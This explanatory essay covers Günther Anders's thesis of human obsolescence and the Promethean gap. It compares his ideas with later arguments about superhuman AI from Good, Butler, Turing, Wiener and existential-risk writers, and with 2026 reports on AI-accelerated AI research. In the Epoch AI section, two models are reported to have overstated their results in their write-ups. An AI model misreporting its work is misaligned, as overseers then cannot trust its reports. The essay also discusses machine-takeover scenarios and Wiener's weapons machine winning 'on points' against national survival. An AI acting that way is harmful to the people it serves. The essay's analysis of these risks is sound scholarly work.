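# Günther Anders's obsolescence thesis and later arguments about superhuman AI

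## What did Günther Anders mean by the obsolescence of the human?

Günther Anders (1902–1992) was a German-Jewish philosopher of technology. He argued that people had fallen behind the machines, weapons and organisations they build. In his view, they could no longer imagine, feel or take responsibility for what these products do, and they were becoming superfluous among them. He called this condition *Antiquiertheit*, "obsolescence", and set it out in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956), in English *The Obsolescence of the Human*, adding a second volume in 1980. The nuclear bomb is the central case in the first volume. Readers have returned to Anders over the last decade for other reasons too, and Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, counts artificial intelligence among them.

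### His life and the two volumes

Born Günther Stern in Breslau, Anders was the son of William Stern, the psychologist best known for the intelligence quotient. Fuchs, in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, writes that Anders studied with Martin Heidegger and with Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, who supervised his 1923 doctorate. He fled to Paris after the Reichstag fire of February 1933 and moved three years later to the United States, where he lived on odd jobs on the West Coast. He also did factory work, and Pollman, in *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders*, traces his account of how workers feel in front of machines to the assembly line. He settled in Vienna in 1950. He campaigned against nuclear weapons and, in the 1960s, against the Vietnam War, and he gives this activism as the reason for the 24 years between the two volumes of *The Obsolescence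 of Man*. In Volume II, he writes that theory had seemed a luxury while humanity was in real danger, and that he returned to it because he was "too old for praxis".

The first volume, which Anders told his friend Herbert Marcuse he had "cobbled together", contains four essays. One is about the shame people feel before machines, one about radio and television, one about Samuel Beckett's play *Waiting for Godot*, and the last about the bomb and "apocalypse blindness", Anders's term for the failure to take in that humanity could end. The second volume collects shorter pieces, many of which he had written before 1960. He planned a third volume but never published it. The University of Minnesota Press published the first full English translation of the first volume in 2025, translated by Christopher John Müller and edited by Müller and Christian Dries.

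English readers have less to go on for volume 2. The free English text was translated in 2014 from Josep Monter Pérez's 2011 Spanish edition, and one sentence about computers shows the risk. In the free text, a computer can process in one second a thousand times the data that a thousand people could use in a thousand hours. *On the Soul and Its Discontents*, published by Political Theology, has another version, apparently translated directly from the German, in which the computer produces more than those people could use. The two versions differ by a factor of a thousand. Translating a translation preserves arguments better than phrasing, so any claim that depends on a single word of volume 2 needs checking against the German. Müller's wording of volume 1 is much more reliable.

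### The Promethean gap

Anders's main concept is the *prometheisches Gefälle*, or Promethean gap, named after the Titan who stole fire from the gods and gave it to humans. (Other translations of *Gefälle* are "gradient", "disjunction" and "discrepancy".) Anders defines it as people being out of step with the world of their own products, and more so every day. They fall behind because they cannot transform themselves nearly as fast as they transform their devices.

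He finds the same gap in several places, and lists four pairs:

- making and imagining: people can build things whose consequences they cannot picture
- doing and feeling: people can carry out acts too large for their grief or remorse
- knowledge and conscience: people can know something without its ever weighing on them
- the manufactured device and the human body: the body keeps its old form while devices change around it

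In each pair, the second lags behind the first. Anders pictures a straggling column of marchers with the human body at the very back, still in its folk costume.

His standard example is the hydrogen bomb. In Müller's translation, which Dawsey quotes, "We can make hydrogen bombs but are insufficiently able to imagine the consequences". In his essay on the bomb, Anders compares the human faculties one at a time. People can plan and carry out the destruction of a large city, but when they try to imagine the result, they get only an indistinct picture of smoke, blood and rubble. They can feel, or take responsibility for, far less than they can imagine. He then says that we can murder thousands, perhaps imagine ten dead, and mourn or repent of one at most. He did not measure these numbers but uses them to illustrate scale, and they change from page to page (the thousands become tens of thousands,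 and elsewhere hundreds of thousands).

Anders worries that human faculties differ in how far they can expand, as well as in their present reach. He sees no defect in unequal reach alone, and says it would probably make no biological sense for all the faculties to reach equally far. But people can expand making and thinking more or less at will, imagination far less, and feeling hardly at all. A bigger bomb gets the extra engineering it needs, but nobody's grief grows to match. The gap therefore widens with every technical advance, even if people stay exactly as they were, and past some point a person's actions and feelings no longer concern the same object.

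Anders cites newspaper reports about two bomber pilots as evidence. When an interviewer asked the first what he had thought about during his flight, he said he kept thinking about the $175 he still owed on his refrigerator. The second spent the years after the war trying and failing to take in what he had done, then withdrew to a monastery. A year later, newspapers quoted him as saying, "I still don't get it." The two cases illustrate the thesis well but are weak evidence for it. Anders counts both the man who felt too little and the man who tried hard to feel enough as support. A pilot with adequate remorse would count against the thesis, but Anders gives no way of telling when remorse is adequate.

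Anders answers one objection, that this is just the familiar difference between abstract thought, which ranges widely, and perception, which stays with the concrete case. He grants some connection, but replies that destroying a city is not a feat of abstraction and that the imagining people fail at is not an act of perception. The gap he describes is between what people do and what they can take in, and better information will not close it. Anders says people already know what a nuclear war would bring, but they "only" know it. He suspects that they sometimes call out "I know, I know!" to avoid having to know any more.

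Anders exempts no one. The supreme commander understands the bomb no better than the infantryman, and the president no better than the miner. Anders concludes that no one is competent in this matter, and that power over the apocalypse lies in the hands of the incompetent. Dawsey, writing for a socialist magazine, thinks this goes too far. He argues that attributing the failure to human beings as such leaves out the conflict between workers and owners, and the question of what capital does to technology. That seems a fair criticism of Anders's analysis of who decides, but it doesn't undermine his claim about imagination and feeling, since an owner's capacity for grief is no larger than a worker's.

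Anders refuses to treat the pace of production as the standard that everything else should meet, so he does not conclude that people ought to catch up with their machines. He suggests that the products may change too fast and require more adaptation than people are capable of. His remedy is to train the moral imagination so that people can grasp what they are already doing. A reviewer in Public Discourse finds his appeal to feeling too vague to guide anyone and would replace it with Christian metaphysics.

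Anders also tells his readers that he exaggerates. He says that some things are invisible at their natural size, so a writer has to enlarge them as a microscope does. He therefore describes certain changes in people as complete when they have barely started. His most unqualified statements about what humans have become are best read as claims about how humans are changing, which makes them harder to refute and harder to score as predictions.

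By 1979 Anders had extended the gap, writing in the introduction to volume 2 that people now produce more than they can use, and even more than they can need. He compares humanity to a condemned man in *The Thousand and One Nights* who must eat a hundred loaves to save his life, and cannot. He adds that people today, unlike the condemned man, set out the loaves for themselves.

### Four things in one word

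Pollman notes that "antiquatedness" would be a more literal translation of the title than "obsolescence". It would also keep the German word's sense of time, in which an antiquated person belongs to an earlier date than the things around them. In English, calling something obsolete usually means that something better has replaced it. Political Theology's *Promethean Speculations* offers a third reading, in which something is obsolete when it has lost its purpose and its place in the world. Anders's usage allows all three meanings. In volume 2 he also applies the word to freedom, death, history, labour, space and time, so it helps to ask each time what has become obsolete, and compared with what.

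Anders often means that human imagination, feeling and responsibility have fallen behind what people can do. He is comparing one human capacity with another, which is why he says that "the human being is smaller than itself". This kind of obsolescence does not require a machine, such as a hydrogen bomb, to be better than a person at anything.

Anders puts the body on the same list, but it falls short of devices rather than of a person's own deeds. A device is stronger, more exact and built for its task. What Anders calls Promethean shame, the shame of having been born and not made, comes from this comparison, so it could not exist without superior machines.

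Anders also argues that human labour is becoming obsolete. "The world is overmanned", he writes in 1979, using the American business term. He proposes a "workers quotient", roughly the number of workers out of every hundred whose labour is enough to supply all hundred at the standard of living they have come to expect, and holds that it is falling towards zero in highly industrialised countries. His example is a factory without workers that the Japanese firm Kawasaki was boasting about in 1978. He thinks job losses follow from managers' desire to keep their plants running, not from a desire for unemployment. This kind of obsolescence requires machines that do the work well enough for a firm to prefer them, and it has little to do with anyone's conscience.

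It is also a late addition, or at least a change of emphasis. In volume 1 (1956), Anders insisted that his subject was no longer competition between kinds of labour. The weavers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century were defending their trade against a cheaper way of making the same goods, whereas he objected to the goods themselves, above all the bomb. In volume 2, he writes that the machine has once again become "the competitor and enemy".

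Finally, he means the species. After Hiroshima, not only is every individual mortal, but it is now "humanity as a whole that can be killed", in Müller's translation, which Pollman quotes. Anders regards every year since 1945 as a reprieve, because humanity cannot lose the ability to destroy itself. In volume 2 he adds that genetic manipulation might also end the human species by producing new types of being. People built the bomb and people would use it, and he thinks they might do so because they cannot picture what they are doing. The possible end of the species therefore belongs with the lagging faculties, where people cannot grasp the scale of their own acts, rather than with failing bodies and unwanted labour, where machines do something better or more cheaply.

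Either side can occur without the other. For example, a country could have both a nuclear arsenal and full employment. Anders himself thought that everything in the book came from one root, and in the preface to volume 2 he describes its essays as variations on the mismatch between human faculties. That mismatch fits the bomb well but fits a typesetter replaced by a machine badly, because the typesetter has not failed to imagine anything.

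### What would count as anticipating the AI debate

Four terms from the later debate need a definition before anyone can compare them with Anders.

- *Superhuman AI* is AI that outperforms the best people at most or all intellectual tasks.
- *Alignment* is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or what is good. The worry is a capable system that pursues something else.
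- *Gradual disempowerment* is the argument that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, with no sudden takeover.
- *Successionism* is the view that it would be acceptable, or good, for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. It is a judgement about what would be desirable, and someone can hold it without making any forecast.

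Sentences in Anders that sound like each of these are easy to find, but the resemblance proves little. An earlier writer can share a later argument's conclusion (what will happen, or what would be bad), mechanism (how it comes about), premises (what has to be true for the mechanism to work) or remedy (what people should do) without sharing the rest.

Anders and the Marxists describe a similar mechanism, at least in outline, in which one part of human life changes and another lags. Marxists held that ideas and culture change more slowly than the economic relations underneath them, and Anders recognised this as one case of his gap. But Marxists explained the lag through class and property, while Anders thought it absurd to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one. Their remedies also have little in common, since a change of ownership would not enlarge anyone's imagination.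 Anders shares the machine-breaking weavers' conclusion that some machines are a threat and people may have to stop them, but he reaches it for different reasons.

A shared conclusion counts for the least of the four. Many people have said, for different reasons, that machines would ruin humanity, so a few of them were bound to sound prescient. A shared mechanism counts for more because it is more specific and therefore easier to get wrong.

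Anders could have anticipated a later argument without influencing it, because two people can easily arrive at the same thought separately. Finding the same thought in both texts is enough to show anticipation, but showing influence requires evidence that the later writers read him or learned the idea from someone who had. Before 2025, the first volume was not available in full in English, although parts of it were. Fuchs, for example, quotes the essay on shame from a 2016 English version. The lack of a full translation makes direct influence on English-language writing about AI less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

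## Did Anders foresee machines that surpass people in thought?

Anders partly foresaw such machines. In 1956 he considered it indisputable that people compare badly with "computing machines" (he used the English term) even at thinking, and he told a story in which a computer overrules a famous general on whether to risk a world war. But he had calculation in mind. The machines in his books do one thing very fast, or do more of it than anyone has a use for, and people still do the inventing. Here he differs from I. J. Good, the British mathematician who described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

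### The general and the "Electric Brain"

About halfway through his essay on the shame people feel before machines, Anders turns from private examples to a case in which a machine humiliates someone publicly. His example is Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces in the Korean War.

In Anders's telling, MacArthur proposed measures early in the Korean War that could have set off a third world war. His superiors took the decision away from him and gave it to an "Electric Brain", rather than making it themselves or passing it to people with better political or moral judgement. They did this because he had only a human brain, not because they had special doubts about his intelligence.

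They then "fed" the machine data about the American and enemy economies. Anders stresses that such a computer works from a fixed point of view, which its operators choose beforehand, and accepts only quantities. The calculation could therefore include dead people and devastated countries only as profits or losses, and it could not include whether the war would be just. Within seconds the result was that a wider war would lose money and be catastrophic for the American economy. MacArthur's career was over, and he became president of a company that made office machines, where, Anders suggests, he could at last give orders to the kind of device that had beaten him.

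Anders is relieved by the answer and says that thousands of people may owe their lives to it. He still considers the episode the most momentous defeat humanity has ever inflicted on itself, because people put such a question to a thing and waited for its answer. A yes would have been the same defeat. He doesn't side with MacArthur either. In his view, anyone who transfers another person's responsibility to a device transfers their own too.

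Anders says that when people turn to the machine, they give up their competence to decide their own problems, since they calculate so much worse than it does. (He puns on *rechnen*, to calculate, and *unzurechnungsfähig*, not accountable for one's actions.) They also leave out any problem that nobody can calculate.

In Anders's example, the officials agree in advance to accept the computer's verdict, whichever way it goes, so it is fair to say that they abdicated. The charge depends on that agreement, because ministers routinely consult forecasts and then decide for themselves. His point about problems nobody can calculate does not depend on it. Even a minister who only consults the computer gets a figure for the economic loss but none for the injustice.

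MacArthur and Truman did quarrel over widening the war. Time's report on MacArthur's Senate testimony lists his proposals, which included a blockade and bombing of China and the "unleashing" of Chiang Kai-shek's forces, though he thought an American ground invasion of the mainland would be wrong. Taylor, writing for Warfare History Network, adds that he proposed using atomic bombs. According to Forces News, Truman feared losing control of the situation after Chinese troops crossed the Yalu River in late November 1950, because MacArthur now wanted to carry the war into China. Truman dismissed him in April 1951. MacArthur's second career is also real. In 1952 he became chairman of Remington Rand, which made typewriters and the UNIVAC, one of the first commercial computers. Anders doesn't mention the UNIVAC, though it would have suited his account very well.

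The computer's role in the story is unconfirmed. Anders presents the affair as common knowledge and gives no source, no name for the machine and no date for the calculation. He also leaves out President Truman, who made the decision according to the historical record, which contradicts the story's claim that no human being made it. A government office may well have calculated the cost of a wider war, and a newspaper may have exaggerated the exercise. But no such calculation is needed to explain what happened to MacArthur.

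Anders leaves open whether his account of why MacArthur joined the office-machine company is fact or "Philosophy Fiction". He attaches no such warning to the "Electric Brain" episode, and some later readers have taken it at face value. Political Theology, for example, retells it as history. It is safer to read the episode as a thought experiment, though this weakens Anders's case, because he offered it as the one identifiable historical event among his illustrations.

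His argument about responsibility does not depend on the MacArthur example, because he also makes it in his essay on the bomb. There he writes that people have built "oracle machines" so that they can push responsibility on to them. While the machines hum away, people stand beside them "washing their hands in innocence", as Political Theology's *Technological Totalitarianism* translates it. Nosthoff and Maschewski (2019) note in *The obsolescence of politics* that Anders mentions cybernetics only occasionally, and they quote the wordplay at the centre of this passage, in which a mechanical "response" replaces "responsibility". What people ought to do becomes merely correct, in the way that a chess move is correct. Anders adds that a calculation of gains and losses can handle only finite amounts, so it has to treat human life as a finite amount that something else can outweigh. He concludes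 that the method has already "annihilated" people before any bomb does.

He then says that none of this requires a computer. An organisation that divides a monstrous task into a thousand small ones gets the same result, because each worker carries out one step conscientiously and nobody sees the whole. So people can hide behind a machine as long as they believe it is objective, even if it thinks no better than a general.

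### What Anders's machines are better at

When Anders lists the ways people fall short of their devices, he names strength, speed and precision, and mentions thinking in only one clause. He does describe how someone feels watching a computer at work. The onlooker shakes his head at what it can do rather than congratulating himself on belonging to the species that built it, and the machine "half gives him the creeps and half puts him to shame". The blog Desperado Philosophy quotes this English version and finds it a perceptive description of people facing generative AI. The sentence does fit the feeling, but it contains very little about what the machine can do.

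The other advantages have nothing to do with intellect. Manufactured things last longer than people, and when one fails, an identical one replaces it, so a new light bulb in a sense continues the life of the old one. Engineers also keep redesigning them, while the human body stays the same. Anders quotes an American air force instructor who told his cadets that the human being is a "faulty construction". Anders explains that the instructor meant that people make badly fitting parts for machines, not even that they lose a competition with them.

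Anders's idea of a device is also hard to reconcile with a general intelligence. He holds that a device performs one specialised task and is justified only by that task. Its users merely put up with any other property, such as the heat of a light bulb. He applies the same test to people. When researchers expose volunteers to cold, low pressure and centrifuges so that they can operate new equipment, their performance may be "superhuman" by the body's ordinary standards, but Anders calls it subhuman because it reduces the person to an isolated skill. By that measure, a computer that beat every living mathematician would presumably still be only an excellent calculator.

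In a note he goes further, saying that the real robots of the age are living people who have been turned into parts of equipment, not computers. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener were already writing about machines that might outthink their makers or escape their control, while Anders focused on what people did to themselves to fit in with machines.

Anders returns to computers in the 1979 introduction to volume 2, where he complains that they process far more data than people could ever use. People then look for questions that would justify the answers they already have. He classes computers as "odradeks", Franz Kafka's word for objects with no reason to exist, alongside weapons stockpiles large enough to destroy humanity many times over.

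This is a claim about surplus output, and it would hold for a machine with no understanding at all. A clerk with ten thousand weather tables too many can still read any one of them. A machine of superior intelligence would pose a different problem, since it could produce a plan or a proof that nobody could follow even with unlimited time, and Anders's remark does not reach that far. (Sheer volume can defeat supervision too, because nobody can check ten thousand tables in an afternoon. But a larger staff would solve that, and it would not help with the plan that nobody can follow.)

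In the same introduction, Anders does imagine intellects above the ordinary, but they belong to humans bred to order, not to machines. He fears that cloning and genetic manipulation will go ahead simply because they are possible, and says engineers might use them to manufacture "superhumans" such as musical geniuses and mathematicians.

He also does not worry about what such people might do to everyone else. He writes that making them would be as great a sacrilege as making a half-ape to tend machines, because in either case engineers treat human beings as raw material. This is harsher than his position in 1956, when he refused to treat the fixity of species as binding, pointing out that nature itself often produces mutations, and objected only to people remaking themselves for the sake of their devices. In both positions he is concerned with the purpose of the alteration and does not regard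 greater intelligence as the danger.

Anders had the idea of manufactured genius and the idea of a machine that people treat as a higher authority, but he did not combine them into the idea of a machine whose judgement really is better than anyone's.

### Machines that make machines

Anders comes closest to foreseeing machines that surpass people in thought with a principle he calls iteration. In the 1979 introduction, he argues that the first real industrial revolution began when people used machines to produce machines, or at least parts of machines, and he doesn't care when that was. He finds the usual definition of industrial revolutions by their energy sources, such as water or steam, superficial.

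After that, most of what machines produce is itself a means of making further means of production, until a final machine "spits out" something to consume, such as bread or a hand grenade. Even there the chain continues, because using up the product creates a reason to make more. People don't want enough of it unprompted, so another industry, advertising, has to create the demand. Advertising repeats the pattern, since agencies also advertise themselves. People have a place only at the two ends of the chain, as inventors or artisans at the beginning and as users at the end.

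According to Bookmate, Good had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that, since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines would in turn be better designers, and they would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

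Side by side, the two processes look like this:

| | Iteration (Anders, 1979) | Intelligence explosion (Good, 1965) |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | People use machines to make machines or their parts | A machine exceeds the best people at every intellectual activity |
| Who does the designing | Human inventors | The machine |
| What each round adds | More machines and more products | A more capable designer |
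| What is left for people | Inventing at one end, consuming at the other | No further need to invent |

Anders knew that iteration can improve devices as well as copy them, and in 1956 he described the world of products as something people rebuild every day by trial and error. A good lathe, for example, helps an engineer make a more accurate one. But in Anders's chain a human inventor has to think of each improvement, and the inventor's own abilities stay the same, whereas in Good's loop the inventor changes with every round.

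Machines that copy themselves can multiply very quickly without any increase in intelligence. If every machine builds one copy of itself each year, a single machine becomes 1,024 machines of the same design after ten years. Good's loop instead concerns growth in ability. Suppose the first machine has ability *A* and designs a successor with ability *A* + *g*, where *g* is the gain. If every later gain is at least as large as *g*, ability rises without limit. If every gain is half the one before, a first gain of 10 is followed by gains of 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total gain never passes 20.

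An intelligence explosion therefore depends on better designers finding improvements faster than the remaining improvements become harder to find. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be one, but his premises show only that a feedback loop exists, not that it is strong enough to cause an explosion.

Anders and Good were considering much the same computers. In a line quoted on organism.earth, Good says that machines have the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation, while people have the advantage in imagination. Anders could have agreed about the machines' advantage. Good also asked what would follow if the human advantage disappeared, and he wanted to find out, since he thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Anders thought that people's imagination was already failing to keep up with their actions, and he did not ask whether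 a machine might have more imagination than people.

### What happened when AI began to build AI

By 2026 the contrast had practical importance too, because AI companies were using their models to develop the next ones. If this worked like Anders's iteration, the companies would produce far more code and run far more experiments while their models improved at about the old rate, whereas in Good's loop the models' own contribution would make improvement speed up.

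Google DeepMind's report of October 2026 looks much like iteration, because machines produced much of what went into the machines while people still directed the work. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, and its internal index of model capability had kept rising at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

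Evidence from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points towards Good. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to the company's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Good's mechanism, unlike Anders's, predicts faster improvement caused mainly by AI.

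One doubling is still a long way from an explosion, since the faster pace may bring a further rise or settle at a new steady rate. One would also expect machines to do best on well-specified tasks, and choosing a research direction is rarely well specified. Outsiders can't examine the causal claim closely either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers to speed up. In its amended securities filing of November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but on the basis of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

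Google DeepMind's position then became less clear. The News International (November 2026) reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's senior leaders, had called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in its recent gains. His remark, from an interview published on November 29, is hard to reconcile with the October report. The situation may have changed in a few weeks, or he may have been counting help that the October report did not count as a speed-up. A general remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a capability index, so it doesn't justify discarding the October finding, but it does make that finding look less settled.

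In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI came closest to testing the inventor's own job. It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about invention.

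On that test, people were still at the head of Anders's chain, though METR's estimate suggests that machines had joined them there. As Good defined it, his loop begins only when a machine surpasses everyone at everything, but Anthropic's research seems to have sped up well before that point, with people and models sharing the design work. Anders's chain doesn't allow for this, because its inventor is always a person and nothing produced at the end of the chain makes that person a better inventor.

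## Had others already warned of thinking machines, and did AI risk writers read Anders?

Others had warned of thinking machines long before Anders. By 1956, the idea that machines might come to rule people was over ninety years old, and a founder of computer science had discussed it on BBC radio. Writers on AI risk took up that tradition. They seem to have had little contact with Anders's work, and only late, so they probably reached the views they share with him independently.

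### Butler and Turing on machines taking over

In June 1863 the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, later the author of the satirical novel *Erewhon*. Butler treated machinery as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever and developing much faster than plants or animals. He argued that people keep and improve the machines that serve them, so human use acts on machines as natural selection acts on living things. He concluded that people are breeding their own successors and giving them a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that will do for machines what intellect did for humans.

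Butler expected people to become the machines' domestic animals, and to live quite well because the machines would still need them for maintenance and reproduction. He nevertheless called for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. He was partly joking (he imagines "a fertile union between two steam engines"), but his argument explains how this could happen without anyone wanting it. Each person improves a machine simply because it is useful. Butler describes the machines as free of wants too.

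Butler also reached Anders's idea of iteration 116 years before him, remarking that people already used machinery to make machinery. He then described a successor that surpasses people in power and self-control, which Anders's account of iteration doesn't include. But Butler shows no interest in what people do to each other with machines, and nobody in his letter carries out an act too large to imagine or regret.

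Turing (1951) argued in a talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, that people should expect computers to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. His reasons were that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", would not die, and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He gave the talk on The '51 Society, a BBC radio discussion programme produced in Manchester.

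*Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (Hecker, 2018) quotes another remark Turing made in 1951. Even if people could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments, Turing says "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". This sounds much like the shame people feel before machines that Anders described in an essay five years later, but the cause is different. Turing's humility comes from meeting something more intelligent than ourselves, while a person could feel Anders's shame in front of a machine with no intelligence, such as a well-made lathe.

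Turing and Anders also both noticed that machines can escape death. Turing thinks this advantage helps them take control. Anders observes that an identical device can replace a broken one, and asks how this makes mortal people feel.

Unlike Turing, Anders never argued that superior intelligence would let machines take control. He described how people could lose control to machines no more intelligent than they are. In his MacArthur story, officials willingly hand over a decision to a machine that only calculates. Turing's argument leaves out this possibility, which was more pressing with the computers of the 1950s.

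### Wiener and the purpose put into a machine

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the common belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it.

Wiener's evidence was programs that played checkers. A simple program gives numerical weights to factors such as the number and mobility of its pieces, then chooses the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews its past games, calculates which weights would have matched the games it won, and uses them in later games. After 10 to 20 hours of this, Wiener reports, these programs clearly outplayed the people who had programmed them.

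He thought that machines could be dangerous well before they surpassed human intelligence in general, because they were fast. A machine may finish its task before anyone understands what it is doing, and criticism then comes too late. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he can no longer sense where his limbs are. Similarly, an operator who doesn't know when to press an off switch gets little use from having one.

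Wiener then adds that machines, like the magic in fairy tales, follow instructions literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener's modern example is a learning machine that controls the launch of weapons. No one could train it on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" by sacrificing national survival. He concludes that people who start a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want.

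This is already the alignment problem in outline. It closely resembles Anders's complaint, four years earlier, that the "Electric Brain" could not include the injustice of a war in its calculation. Both men saw that a machine answers a narrower question than the one people care about. But a better scoring rule and time to intervene would remove most of Wiener's worry. Anders would have objected even to a machine that got the answer right, because officials would still have used it to avoid making the decision themselves.

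Wiener and Anders also both describe a human faculty that lags behind machines. Wiener wanted people's understanding of a machine to keep pace with its performance, and much of the difficulty he describes comes from missing information. A faster report from the machine would help Wiener's operator but not Anders's two bomber pilots, who already had all the information they needed.

### What Anders made of cybernetics

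Anders certainly knew of cybernetics by 1956. In his essay on the bomb, he describes "oracle machines" that take over responsibility and calls them cybernetic computing machines. Maschewski and Nosthoff (2018) print the German passage in *Passivität im Kostüm der Aktivität*. Their later English article has "electronic automata of consciousness", which wrongly suggests that Anders meant sentient computers. The German word is *Gewissens-Automaten*, automata of conscience, by which he meant devices that relieve people of moral decisions, whether or not the devices were aware of anything.

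Nosthoff and Maschewski concede that Anders rarely mentions cybernetics or its founders by name, and they base their case on his vocabulary. In volume 2, for example, he describes a conformist society as a circular process that never runs perfectly and so must keep correcting itself. They read this as an early version of second-order cybernetics, in which a system regulates itself without any target set from outside. That reading seems generous, because almost any account of a society that keeps itself going will mention correction, and feedback was a familiar idea by 1980.

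Nosthoff and Maschewski are more convincing on adaptation, which the early cyberneticians treated as a basic concept. The political scientist Karl Deutsch applied the approach to governments, and in 1963 he explained revolutions largely as failures of information in the regimes that fell. Anders thought people were adapting to the apparatus, and that a citizen who felt free while doing so was only playing along. His objection to cybernetics was political. Nothing that Nosthoff and Maschewski quote from him addresses Wiener's technical point that a machine can learn to do things its programmer did not foresee.

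### Signs of influence

Earlier warnings about machine control influenced later ones, but Anders was not part of this line of influence. Turing and Wiener both name Butler. Hecker reports that AI risk writers regularly invoke Good, who described the intelligence explosion. He takes the remark about feeling humbled from a 2017 text by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who writes about AI control.

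Hecker's Cambridge dissertation uses the work of Martin Heidegger, Hannah Arendt and Anders to examine research on existential risk, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term potential. Hecker argues that the field draws on many disciplines but makes little use of history or political theory, and that its authors therefore believe they are almost alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the concept of existential risk, wrote in 2009 that recent years had produced "three serious books and one major paper" on it. Hecker replies that philosophers have discussed for centuries how technology affects human agency and value, and takes the three post-war authors as one possible starting point.

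The chapter on AI draws several parallels with Anders, including one about indifference. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, said in 2008 that an AI would neither hate nor love people, who are made of "atoms that it can use for something else". Anders had imagined that the atom bomb, if it could speak, would say it is all the same whether the world exists or not. To the bomb, a person, a loaf and a forest are all just matter. Hecker calls the two passages "uncannily close". Both describe indifference, but Anders's bomb has no use for the atoms, so the comparison leaves out Yudkowsky's explanation of why a system with some other aim would take people apart.

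Hecker also recalls Anders's claim that technology has become "the subject of history", while people merely accompany it. Hecker suggests that superintelligence would be the ultimate vindication of this claim. A machine would then literally direct events. But Anders thought the claim was already true of the technology he knew. A superintelligence would only show that a similar claim had become true later, for a different reason.

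Anders thought that humanity could never leave the age of possible self-destruction alive, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky think that a well-designed superintelligence could reduce the other dangers and bring humanity out of its high-risk period. Hecker compares this to hiring an artificial Atlas to carry the responsibility that people find too heavy, which fits Anders's account of why people turn to oracle machines. Hecker's chapter then concludes that humanity's best hope of rescuing itself is "to end itself", on the grounds that any future with superintelligence must be post-human. That step needs an argument, because people might live alongside such a machine and remain much as they are. Hecker does not discuss positive visions of that future.

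Hecker presents all this as convergence, saying that people who fear AI illustrate the older philosophers' concerns without being aware of it. This counts against influence, since Hecker was looking for connections between Anders and the field and had every reason to mention a direct one. Searching the footnotes of Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Russell and Toby Ord, another leading philosopher of existential risk, would give stronger evidence, and any of them could still have mentioned Anders in passing.

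Some recent papers on AI name Anders but make little use of him. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) builds its argument on Good, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Its conclusion credits Anders with the point that human beings have fallen behind the products of their own power. The paper cites a 2016 Routledge translation of the first volume, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that the 2025 Minnesota edition is the first complete one in English.

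Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, mentions Anders in one sentence of a discussion of AI risks that people overestimate. She takes his "antiquatedness" as a name for the existential fear that new technologies arouse. This is nearly the opposite of his view, because Anders complained that people were not frightened enough.

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy is a more promising link because he has written about both the history of cybernetics and Anders's thinking on catastrophe. Hecker mentions him only in a footnote, among writers on risk. Dupuy's interest in both subjects does not by itself show that anyone working on AI took an idea of Anders's from him.

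### The hindsight objection

Anders might have been right early even if he influenced nobody. But he wrote hundreds of pages and exaggerated on principle, and a writer who does that will seem to have predicted something. Suppose his two volumes contain 200 sweeping claims, each with a one-in-twenty chance of looking right decades later by luck. About ten of them will look right, and admirers will quote those.

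Nosthoff and Maschewski match Anders's oracle machines to Facebook, although he was writing about computers that calculate whether to go to war. They also suggest that the state of digital politics can serve as proof that his method was apt, but they already knew what digital politics looked like when they chose the passages.

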